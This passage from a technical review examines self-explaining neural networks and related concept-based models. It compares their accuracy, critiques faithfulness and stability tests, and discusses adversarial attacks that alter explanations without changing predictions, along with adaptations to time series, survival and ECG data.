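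COMPAS is the more informative comparison because its concepts are the columns of the table, so logistic regression is the same weighted sum with fixed coefficients. Letting the coefficients vary raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Both accuracies are fairly low because some people in the data have identical entries but different labels, so no model can get all of them right. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already removed people whose label differed from that of at least 80% of the others with the same entries.

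Researchers disagree about how the gradient penalty affects accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola often saw accuracy rise with a moderate penalty, probably because it discourages overfitting. The Amsterdam students found that as the penalty grew, accuracy fell significantly more than the 2018 paper had reported. *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks* compares the original design with two redesigns on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at penalty weights from 0.0001 to 1. The accuracies were so similar that the researchers did not use them to choose between the designs.

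The Amsterdam students' most damaging finding, reported in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, is that they had difficulty finding any input whose explanation made sense, and the ones they found were not representative. They think it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid, since many factors influence an experiment. Gandini and Genoni, two students at the University of Trento, later reused the Amsterdam code in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*. They also reached 98.9% on MNIST and found that the network failed to provide meaningful explanations, while LIME and Integrated Gradients did better. This evidence is only partly independent because the code was the same, but it confirms that a network can classify almost every digit correctly and still give explanations that people can't use.

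Gandini and Genoni also used a confounded version of MNIST, where accuracy was only 34%. There, the two post-hoc methods revealed a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

### Larger images, but fixed coefficients

Two later designs work on ImageNet, and both drop the varying coefficients. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) removes the coefficient network because it needs so many parameters. It adds three parts to an ordinary classifier: a layer that computes concepts, a decoder that rebuilds the image from them, and a second classifier that predicts the class from the concepts alone. This second classifier is a single layer whose weights are the same for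 every input, and it is trained partly to agree with the main classifier. The model needs about 60% of the memory and training time of a self-explaining network.

They compared it with a self-explaining network of their own, using ResNet-18, a standard image network, in both. These are the results without any human concept labels:

| | Self-explaining network | Main classifier | Concept classifier | The two classifiers agree |
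|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50% | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| ImageNet | 58.55% | 65.09% | 59.73% | 90.22% |
| AwA2 (50 animal species) | 76.41% | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 58.81% | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |

Sarkar and colleagues emphasise the accuracy of their main classifier, which doesn't use the concepts. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.2 points with 5, 10 or 15 concepts. It is fairer to compare the self-explaining network with their concept classifier, since both predict through concepts. On ImageNet, this reduces their method's lead from 6.5 points to 1.2, or to 0.2 using the 58.73% that another table in the same paper gives for the concept classifier.

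The two classifiers also disagree on about one ImageNet photograph in ten. In those cases, the user sees reasons for a class other than the one the model predicted, a problem that built-in explanations were meant to prevent.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, keep the explanation in the calculation. Despite the model's name, its coefficients don't depend on the input at all. They describe it as a self-explaining network whose coefficients are "constant, quantized and sparse". Every coefficient is $-\alpha$, 0 or $\alpha$, with the same $\alpha$ throughout, so a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. They build the model in four steps:

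1. Train an ordinary image classifier and keep 50 of its final features.
2. Fit a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from these features, and keep only its largest weights, five per class on average.
3. Replace each of these weights with their average size $\alpha$, keeping its sign. Weights of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.5, for example, become 0.7, −0.7 and 0.7.
4. Freeze this layer, retrain the rest of the network so that the features adapt to it, and repeat from step 2.

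Because its coefficients are constant, Q-SENN needs no gradient penalty, which is one reason it can handle large images. With ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary classifier:

| | Ordinary classifier | Q-SENN |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 (birds) | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.3% |
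| TravelingBirds | 39.4% | 67.3% |

TravelingBirds uses the same bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. The background depends on the species in the training images but not in the test images. The ordinary classifier loses more than half of its accuracy, while Q-SENN keeps 78% of its accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a model with so few features per class lacks the capacity to learn all the misleading backgrounds and has to concentrate on more general features. Repeating the procedure also helps (accuracy was 63.9% without repetition), but rounding the weights does not (accuracy was 70.0% without rounding).

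Norrenbrock and colleagues also measured how well the features match attributes that people had labelled in the bird photographs, such as a red wing. The score was 2.2 for Q-SENN, 1.0 for the ordinary classifier and 3.0 for a concept bottleneck model trained on attribute labels. Their evaluation included no experiments with people, which they acknowledge are needed to measure interpretability for humans.

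Q-SENN, which has fixed coefficients, gets within two points of an ordinary classifier on ImageNet. The only ImageNet result here for coefficients that vary is 58.55%, from Sarkar and colleagues' self-explaining network, and the fixed-weight concept classifier trained alongside it scored higher. The results for Q-SENN and Sarkar and colleagues' network are not directly comparable because the underlying networks differ, but they fit Lobet and Chiaromonte's doubts about combining learned concepts with learned coefficients.

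### Seven tables on which logistic regression keeps up

Comparing models on tables is simpler because every model uses the same columns. Hammer and colleagues tested IMN, which generates a new linear model for each row, on seven datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They also tested their regularized version, which adds a penalty that makes each linear model predict nearby points. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

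| Dataset | Columns | Logistic regression | IMN | Regularized IMN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 20 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Software defects | 21 | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| Credit card approval | 14 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Christine | 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.818 |
| Jasmine | 144 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
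| Fabert | 800 | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.937 |
| **Average** | | **0.820** | **0.808** | **0.818** | **0.829** |

(The last three datasets come from a machine-learning competition.)

Hammer and colleagues stress that the regularized version beats plain IMN, as it does on five of the seven datasets, and that it is competitive with the best methods. But logistic regression does as well as the regularized version, winning on three datasets, losing on three and tying on one. It also beats plain IMN on four and loses on two. On average, letting the coefficients vary did not improve accuracy on these datasets. A bank that used logistic regression for the credit data would have one list of coefficients for all applicants, which anyone could check in advance, and would lose no accuracy compared with the regularized model.

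There was also little to gain. CatBoost, which doesn't have to produce readable coefficients, leads logistic regression by only 0.009 on average, so a fixed weighted sum already captures most of what these columns can predict. The ranking of the two simpler models depends heavily on Christine. Hammer and colleagues' tuning procedure resulted in a very strong penalty there, and a weaker one would have done noticeably better on the test data. Without Christine, the regularized version would lead logistic regression by 0.004.

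The results on these seven datasets may not hold for tables in general. Hammer and colleagues chose datasets on which standard methods do relatively badly, and left out the largest ones to limit computation. Varying coefficients did help on COMPAS and on Kadra and colleagues' 35 datasets. Logistic regression is quick to fit, so it makes sense to try it first and use varying coefficients only if they predict clearly better.

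The experiment gives some evidence that more reliable coefficients need not reduce accuracy. As Hammer and colleagues increased the weight of their penalty, the error of the explanations quickly fell to almost zero, and the AUROC generally rose until the penalty became too strong.

### Deleting a concept from the sum

Faithfulness is harder to measure than accuracy because we usually don't know how much each concept matters to a trained network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate this by setting one concept's coefficient to zero for a given input, leaving everything else unchanged, and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They repeat this for every concept and correlate the falls with the coefficients. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the concepts with large coefficients are the ones that matter. They ran the test on the UCI tables, alongside LIME and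 SHAP, and on MNIST with learned concepts.

The invented digit from earlier shows what the test measures. The model gave "7" a probability of 71%:

| Deleted concept | Coefficient for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Probability of "7" afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 2.0 | 1.6 | 43% | 28 points |
| Loop | −1.0 | −0.1 | 79% | −8 points |
| Top bar | 0.4 | 0.2 | 69% | 2 points |

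The correlation between the coefficients and the falls is a high 0.97, but these numbers didn't come from a trained network or an image. The correlation follows from the table alone, so it can't be evidence about what a network uses.

The algebra is clearer for scores than for probabilities. Deleting concept $i$ removes one term from a sum:

$$\sum_j \theta_j(x)h_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_j(x)h_j(x) \;=\; \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$$

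Deleting a concept lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, $\theta_i h_i$, whatever the coefficients are. The test therefore compares $\theta_i$ with $\theta_i h_i$. If it used contributions instead of coefficients, their correlation with the fall in score would always be 1 (unless all the contributions were equal). The match is less exact when the test measures probabilities, because the deletion also changes the scores of the other classes.

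This means that the test can't detect false coefficients. For $y = x_1 + 3x_2$, the false rule that gives all the credit to $x_1$ produces the coefficients (7, 0) at the point (2, 4). Deleting $x_1$ from the sum lowers the output by 14 and deleting $x_2$ does nothing, just as the coefficients suggest. At some points the test even prefers the false rule to the true one:

| Point | Coefficients | Fall without $x_1$ | Fall without $x_2$ | Correlation |
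|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | True: (1, 3) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | False: (7, 0) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 1) | True: (1, 3) | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| (10, 1) | False: (1.3, 0) | 13 | 0 | 1 |

With two concepts, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The true coefficients fail at (10, 1) because $x_1$ is so large that it contributes more than $x_2$ despite its smaller coefficient. The test scores the coefficients poorly for being slopes rather than contributions, although the gradient penalty trains them to be slopes.

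Any black box $F$ can pass the test in the same way if its coefficients are $\theta_i = F(x)h_i / \lVert h \rVert^2$. If the concepts and the output are positive, a concept with a higher value has both a larger coefficient and a larger contribution, so the two rankings always agree.

Deleting a concept with the coefficients held fixed shows only how much its term added to this score, which the list of contributions already gives.

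### Changing the input and running the model again

The alternative is to change the input itself and rerun the whole network, including the coefficient network. Setting $x_2$ to zero at the point (2, 4) makes the false rule return the coefficients (1, 0), and the output falls from 14 to 2. According to the explanation (7, 0), removing $x_2$ should have made no difference, so this test shows that the explanation is wrong.

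The difference between the two tests has a simple form. Let $x'$ be an input in which concept $i$ is zero and all the other concepts keep their values. The output of the rerun minus the output after deletion is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \big(\theta_j(x') - \theta_j(x)\big)\, h_j(x)$$

In the example, this sum is $(1 - 7) \times 2 = -12$, the difference between the 2 that the network returns and the 14 that deletion leaves. If the coefficients are constant, as in logistic regression or Q-SENN, the sum is zero and the two tests agree. In a self-explaining network they can differ even if the gradient penalty is zero at $x$, because the penalty covers only tiny changes and removing a whole concept is usually a large one.

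When a COMPAS model scores a person with several previous convictions, deleting the term for convictions shows how many points it added to the score. A defence lawyer would probably rather know what the score would have been without any convictions. That requires rerunning the model with convictions set to zero, because the model might also change the weight it gives to age.

Rerunning the model with a concept removed is easy when the concepts are columns of a table, although it can create implausible cases, such as a young child with ten convictions. It is harder with learned concepts, because an edit such as erasing a diagonal stroke from an image may change several concepts at once. The edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data, so an odd prediction could be due to the editing. Deleting a concept's term from the sum avoids these problems only because it leaves the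 coefficient network's input unchanged.

Two of the measures that Hammer and colleagues used involve retraining the model without a feature. Retraining shows whether accurate prediction requires the feature, but not whether a particular trained model uses it. Suppose a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. A model retrained without that column would use Fahrenheit instead and predict just as well, even though the original model depended completely on Celsius.

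Sarkar and colleagues ran a deletion test in which the unchanged image may have mattered. They rescaled all concept values to between 0 and 1, set those above a threshold to zero and measured accuracy using the remaining concepts. They regard lower accuracy as a sign that the deleted concepts were essential to the decision:

| | AwA2 before | AwA2 after | CUB-200 before | CUB-200 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
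| Self-explaining network | 76.41% | 61.39% | 58.81% | 47.22% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.61% | 40.29% | 64.17% | 36.11% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, no concept labels | 79.29% | 37.61% | 61.49% | 34.38% |

Sarkar and colleagues had expected a large drop in accuracy for the self-explaining network because it predicts directly through its concepts, but its accuracy dropped the least. A likely reason is that its coefficient network still received the complete image. Even with the strongest concepts removed, the coefficients of the remaining ones can carry enough information to identify the species. The other two models have no second route from the image to the prediction. A simpler possible explanation is that the same threshold may have removed fewer concepts from the self-explaining network.

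## Stability of explanations under small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's third aim is stability, which means that similar inputs should get similar explanations. For example, two scans of the same handwritten 7 that differ only by a little noise should get nearly the same explanation. A deletion test examines one input at a time, so it doesn't measure stability.

### The stability ratio

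To measure stability at an input $x$, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search its neighbourhood for the point $x'$ at which the explanation changes most relative to the concepts:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert}$$

Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the coefficients change by 0.5 while the concepts change by 0.1, the ratio is 5. A lower ratio is better, and the maximum ratio is an estimate of $L$, the limit that condition P3 places on changes in the coefficients. For post-hoc methods, the method's scores replace $\theta(x)$ and the raw input replaces $h(x)$.

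Most COMPAS columns hold categories, so very small changes to them make no sense. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), a companion paper about post-hoc methods, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compare only real people from a COMPAS test set of about 600. They write that no single value of the ratio is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods.

Finding the maximum is easy for a self-explaining network, because software can compute how the ratio changes with the input and move the input step by step in the direction that raises it. This isn't possible for methods like LIME. For the post-hoc methods they used Bayesian optimization, which uses the ratios found so far to guess where a higher one might be and tries there next. Each try requires a new explanation, so they limited LIME to 40 tries and the other methods to 200. (The companion paper also limits SHAP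 to 40.)

The self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable than all the post-hoc methods. The companion paper shows how unstable those methods can be. A barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps for the two images looked remarkably different.

### Whether the comparison was fair

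The unequal searches favoured the post-hoc methods. A search that stops early can underestimate the maximum ratio but not overestimate it, so LIME is probably less stable than its 40 tries showed. The self-explaining network had the lower ratio even though its search was more thorough.

Random sampling made LIME and SHAP look less stable. Each explanation used 100 random samples, so two explanations of the same input can differ. If sampling changes an explanation by 0.05 and the search compares inputs 0.01 apart, chance alone produces a ratio of 5.

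For tabular data, the concepts are the raw columns, so the denominators are the same. With learned concepts, the denominators are not comparable, because doubling every concept's value and halving its coefficient would cut the ratio to a quarter without changing any prediction.

Even for tabular data, the ratio's numerator measures different things for different methods. The test uses the network's coefficients, but several of its competitors, such as SHAP, report contributions. For $y = x_1 + 3x_2$, the coefficients never change, so their ratio is 0. The contributions, $x_1$ and $3x_2$, change with the input and get a ratio of 3, although they describe the same linear model equally well. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model's output is, because they add up to it. The same is true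 of a self-explaining network's contributions, which the 2018 test didn't measure.

Finally, a ratio depends on both the model and the explanation method. The companion paper used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on the UCI tables, and a random forest's output changes in jumps. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers and found that which one was most stable depended on the explanation method. The 2018 result is good evidence that the network's coefficients change slowly on tabular data, but it is weaker evidence that its explanations as a whole are more stable than SHAP's, and it gives little indication of how much more stable they are.

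### Moving the concepts while keeping the prediction

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts instead of the coefficients. They used the original code to train a 12-concept model on MNIST. They then took an image $x$ of a 9 and a target image $x_t$ of a 2, and looked for an altered 9, $x^*$, that minimises

$$\lVert h(x^*) - h(x_t) \rVert + \lambda \times \text{classification loss}$$

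The first term pulls the concepts towards those of the 2, and the second keeps the prediction at "9". The search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in many small steps and keeps each pixel within 0.3 of its original value.

The altered image still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as one, but its concept values were close to those of the 2. To judge how close, the researchers measured the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in concept space, once among images of the same digit and once among images of other digits. Attacked images were typically closer to an image of a different digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The result is strong because the attack tried only 100 random targets, while the ordinary distances came from a search of the whole test set.

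The coefficients hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the image were a 2, and do not explain why they didn't. But if a model combines the concepts of a 2 with the coefficients of a 9 and outputs "9", its recognition of the digit must depend heavily on the coefficients, as Sarkar and colleagues' deletion test also suggested.

The stability ratio misses this attack because the change in concepts is in the denominator. In the invented digit example, an attacker could change the concepts as follows without changing any coefficient:

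| | Original value | Contribution to "7" | Value after attack | Contribution to "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Loop | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Top bar | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.24 |
| Score of "7" | | 1.7 | | 1.7 |
| Score of "2" | | 0.8 | | 0.8 |

Both scores are the same as before, but the main reason for "7" is now the top bar instead of the diagonal stroke. The coefficients didn't change, so the ratio is 0, the best possible value. Harmless noise that moved the concepts by 0.05 and the coefficients by 0.1 would have a ratio of 2. A search for the highest ratio therefore favors inputs that barely move the concepts, and it would never choose this attack.

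When a model has more concepts than classes and its coefficients are fixed, the concept values can in principle always change without changing any class score. With 12 concepts and 10 classes, they can do so in at least two independent directions. An attacker has even more freedom in practice, because only the highest score has to stay highest. The attacker still needs a small change to the pixels that produces the required concept values, but nothing in the 2018 loss prevents that.

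Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025), in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, found a more extreme case when they directly altered the concepts and coefficients of an MNIST model. As the alteration grew, accuracy fell and then recovered. At full strength, the alteration had made high concept values and coefficients low and low ones high, and the model was again about as accurate as at any point in the test. They measured only accuracy, but this means a prediction can stay the same while its explanation is reversed. An attacker would need access to the model's internals to do this.

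### The prototype network

Zheng and colleagues also attacked Li and colleagues' prototype network, which uses distances to prototypes as its concepts. Its coefficients are fixed, so its stability ratio is 0 everywhere. The attack moved each image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards those of other digits, again without changing the prediction.

Before the attack, an image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype of a 2 was 1.12 away, and a prototype of a 0 was closer, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, so the explanation shown to a user would contradict the prediction. In four of the five published examples, the attack made a prototype of a wrong digit the nearest one. Across the test set, the altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest other digit.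 Small changes to the image can therefore make the model's explanations useless, even though its stability ratio is perfect.

Zheng and colleagues suggest limiting how fast the concepts can change with the pixels, or training on attacked images. *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks* followed the first suggestion by adding a penalty on the encoder's slopes. With pixel changes limited to 0.2, the attack again worked on an original self-explaining network but rarely on the redesigned one. The penalty may not be the reason, because the redesign also groups images by class, and a concept that only means "is a 9" is hard to change while the model still classifies the image as a 9.

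### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) developed three attacks that change the concepts a model detects but not its predictions. Erasure removes a concept the model had detected, introduction adds one it had not, and confounding does both. In their example, an attacker makes the model report severe bone spurs on a knee X-ray without changing its overall grade for the disease. A doctor might then prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

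They write that the attacks work on any concept-based model and mention self-explaining networks in their introduction, but they tested only concept bottleneck models, which learn from human concept labels. A self-explaining network is probably no harder to attack, since it doesn't have to predict through its concepts alone, but they didn't test this.

Their defence, robust concept learning, has two alternating steps. The first alters each training image slightly so that the model gets as many concepts wrong as possible. The second trains the model to give the correct concepts for the altered image too. In their preferred version, only the concept part learns during the first half of training. The table shows the share of targeted concepts that an attack removed, and the error in the main task:

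| | ConceptMNIST | CUB (birds) | OAI (knee X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concepts removed** | | | |
| Ordinary attack, standard model | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Erasure attack, standard model | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Erasure attack, defended model | 18% | 23% | 1% |
| **Task error** | | | |
| Standard model | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Defended model | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

(The error is the share of wrong answers for the first two datasets and the typical size of the error in the disease grade for the third. The standard model learns concepts and predictions together.)

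The defence clearly works against these attacks. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without it as similar, but the defended model misclassifies 28% of the birds instead of 19%, which is a large loss of accuracy. The defence also needs correct concept labels, so a self-explaining network couldn't use it unchanged. One could train the encoder to return the same concepts for the altered image as for the original, but an encoder can also do this by making its concepts less informative.

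### Firmware: stable explanations and wrong predictions

A 2026 study by Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, seems to contradict these results. They trained a self-explaining network to detect malware in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers. They turned the first 1,024 bytes of each program file into a 32 × 32-pixel grey image. The network used eight concepts to sort the files into benign software, malware and "hackware", meaning security tools that can look suspicious. They set the weight of the stability penalty to zero.

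They then changed each pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, using three attacks designed to make the prediction wrong. FGSM takes one step in the most damaging direction, PGD takes ten smaller steps, and MI-FGSM also takes ten but carries momentum from one step to the next. They compared the explanations before and after each attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other.

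| | No attack | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Similarity of concepts | | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of coefficients | | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Similarity of contributions | | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| Accuracy of an ordinary network | | 64.8% | 46.0% | 44.4% |
| Similarity of its internal features | | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

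Under attack, the network's answers were almost all wrong, but its explanations barely changed direction. Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the attacks damage the decision and leave the concepts intact. They also trained an ordinary network of almost the same size. Its features were just as stable, so this stability is not an advantage of the self-explaining design. The ordinary network also kept far more of its accuracy.

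Two concept vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and still produce different classes. Suppose class A has coefficients (1, 1) and class B has (0.8, 1.15). With concepts (10, 10), A scores 20 and B scores 19.5. If the concepts change to (8, 12), A still scores 20, but B scores 20.2. The similarity is high because both concepts remain large and positive, but the class depends on the small difference between them. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in a vector's length, and Georgiades and colleagues found that the distance between the original and altered concepts grew steadily with the strength of the attack.

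The stability may not be desirable, either. When a model changes its answer from "benign" to "malware", an analyst needs an explanation that shows what changed, and one that stays nearly the same can't help much.

The composition of the dataset makes the other results hard to interpret. Of its 38,887 files, 97.9% are benign, so a program that always answers "benign" would be right 97.9% of the time. The deletion tests look different with this in mind:

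| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "benign" | 97.9% |
| Complete network | 99.4% |
| Without the least important concept | 98.3% |
| With only the most important concept | 98.2% |
| Without the most important concept | 7.9% |
| Without the two most important concepts | 2.3% |

Georgiades and colleagues take the figures as evidence that the concepts carry information needed for the prediction. But using the most important concept alone does only 0.3 points better than always predicting "benign". Removing the top two leaves an accuracy close to the share of files that are not benign (2.1%), as one would expect if the network then classified almost every file as suspicious. A single concept that adds a large, nearly constant amount to the "benign" score could produce all these results without giving an analyst any information about a particular file.

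Georgiades and colleagues also converted the contributions back into maps over the 1,024 bytes to compare them directly with those from post-hoc methods. Under the FGSM attack, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were more stable than the self-explaining network, and Grad-CAM was less stable. This reverses part of the 2018 ranking, but the network was trained without the penalty, and the result comes from one dataset and one training run.

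### Why the two studies disagree

The attacks had opposite aims. Zheng and colleagues searched for a change in the concepts that would leave the prediction alone, while Georgiades and colleagues searched for a change in the prediction and then looked at what had happened to the concepts. An attack that gains nothing by moving the concepts will usually leave most of them in place. Sinha and colleagues tried both kinds on the same models. The ordinary attack removed at most 4% of the targeted concepts, while the erasure attack removed more than 60%. (The ordinary attack was not always harmless, since on ConceptMNIST it also added about half as many new concepts as the image originally had.)

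The two studies also measure change differently. Zheng and colleagues compared the change in concepts with the normal distances between images of the same digit and of different digits. The firmware study makes no such comparison. If two unrelated benign files already have a similarity of 0.95, which is plausible when nearly all files are of one kind, then a similarity of 0.95 after an attack is little evidence of stability. Zheng and colleagues also allowed larger changes to the input, several times those in the firmware study relative to the range of values.

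The two findings are compatible because a self-explaining network's concepts can remain stable under noise, or under an attack on its predictions, and still be easy to change with an attack aimed at the concepts themselves. The coefficients were stable in both studies, even without any penalty in the firmware study, so stable coefficients alone don't show that the gradient penalty has worked.

### Whether explanations should be stable

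Some researchers object that an explanation ought to change quickly where the model does. Imagine a bank whose model rejects applicants once their debts exceed about 40% of their income:

$$\text{approval} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{100(d - 0.4)}}$$

The slope is −25 at a debt share of $d = 0.40$ and −0.7 at 0.45, so the correct slopes have a stability ratio of nearly 500. An explanation that gave every applicant a slope of −3 would have a perfect ratio of 0 but be wrong for applicants at both debt shares. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same criticism of the ratio. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three methods on simple models with known explanations. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

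Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose measuring the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model's behaviour. One of their measures divides the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation, and another divides it by the change in the model's output scores. The second would detect the attack in the digit example, where the contributions changed a great deal but the scores did not change. The first might miss it, because the concepts are an internal representation and they also changed a great deal. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect result on both measures, so neither can replace a test of whether the explanation is correct.

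*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) faults explanations that are much more sensitive to input changes than the model they describe. The two gradient maps of the bull mastiff look suspect by this standard, since the classifier's confidence hardly changed. The steep slopes of the bank's model are fine.

Training can ease this conflict by making the model smoother. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that smoother models also guarantee more stable explanations from several post-hoc methods, including SHAP. Smoothing is a good answer to the objection when the smoother model predicts just as well. But a smooth model will be wrong about people near a real threshold, such as an income limit for a benefit, so smoothing is a bad answer in those cases.

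Stability can also hide discrimination that an auditor is looking for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the explanations for two people in the COMPAS data who differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. The two explanations agree more closely when the model is trained with the gradient penalty. This is an improvement if training has made the model weigh their other characteristics in the same way. But an auditor checking an existing model for discrimination needs to see any difference in how it treats the two people, so an explanation method that hid the difference would be harmful.

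How much stability matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on its output, including erratic ones, while someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon should get explanations even more stable than the model. Hancox-Li (2020) develops this argument in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*. Measurements always contain small errors, so an explanation that changes completely within the margin of error probably doesn't describe a real pattern.

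But Hancox-Li also asks for agreement between different models that predict equally well, which is a much stricter requirement than stability around one input. Dong and Rudin found that, among almost equally accurate models for COMPAS, those that rely more on race rely less on criminal history. A self-explaining network trained on these data could therefore have perfectly stable coefficients and still give only one of many possible explanations.

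## Versions for time series, survival times and heart recordings

An explanation can be stable and still be wrong. This is hard to detect on real data, because nobody knows the right coefficients. Researchers who generate data from their own equations can compare the model's coefficients with those equations. With hospital records, they can usually judge only whether an explanation looks plausible to an expert. That is a weaker test, because an explanation may highlight what a doctor expects to see while the model's prediction depends on something else.

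The difference matters for three adaptations of the self-explaining design. GVAR, by Marcinkevičs and Vogt, forecasts several time series at once. *CoxSE*, by Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), estimates patients' risk of death over time. *ECG-IMN*, by Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

| | GVAR | CoxSE | ECG-IMN |
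|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Recent values of every series | Characteristics of a patient | Every voltage reading in the recording |
| Meaning of a coefficient | Weight of one series in the forecast of another | Effect of a characteristic on the logarithm of the risk | Weight of one reading in the score for a diagnosis |
| Penalties | On large coefficients and on changes over time | Gradient penalty and L1 penalty | L1 penalty |
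| Known truth | Links and their signs, in simulated data | Risk formula, for three of five datasets | None |

### Forecasting several series with GVAR

One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other, given everything else in the data. This doesn't imply that changing the first series would change the second. If cold fronts reach one city a day before another, temperatures in the first city Granger-cause those in the second, but heating the first city wouldn't warm the second.

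GVAR forecasts the current values of all series, $x_t$, from their values at the last $K$ time steps:

$$x_t = \Psi_1(x_{t-1})\,x_{t-1} + \dots + \Psi_K(x_{t-K})\,x_{t-K} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each $\Psi_k$ is a table of coefficients that a network computes from the values $k$ steps ago. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of series $j$ in the forecast of series $i$. If the tables never changed, the model would be a vector autoregression, the usual linear model for testing Granger causality.

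A zero in the table doesn't prove that a link is absent, because one series can affect the prediction through another's coefficient. In one of Marcinkevičs and Vogt's simulations, a population of $x$ prey hunted by $y$ predators grows at a rate of approximately $1.1x - 0.2xy$, which is 3 for 10 prey and 4 predators. A model could reach 3 with coefficients of 1.1 for prey and −2 for predators, or with 0.3 for prey and 0 for predators, where 0.3 is $1.1 - 0.2y$. Predators matter just as much in the second version, but a reader looking for non-zero coefficients would miss them.

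The training loss has two penalties. The first combines the absolute values and squares of the coefficients, which pushes those of unneeded series towards zero. The second replaces the original gradient penalty and limits how much the coefficients change from one time step to the next. Neither rules out the misleading version above, and the first penalty is even smaller for that version at that point because its coefficients are smaller. Only a test on data with known links can show whether training avoids the problem.

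### Choosing the links by reversing time

The coefficients of unrelated series rarely reach exactly zero, so GVAR needs a cut-off. For each pair of series, Marcinkevičs and Vogt take the median absolute coefficient over time at each lag and keep the largest of these medians. They then choose the cut-off as follows:

1. Train one model on the data and another on the same data in reverse order.
2. Flip the direction of every link in the second model. If prey numbers help to predict predator numbers, the reversed data should show the opposite.
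3. Apply a range of cut-offs to both models and measure how well the remaining links agree.
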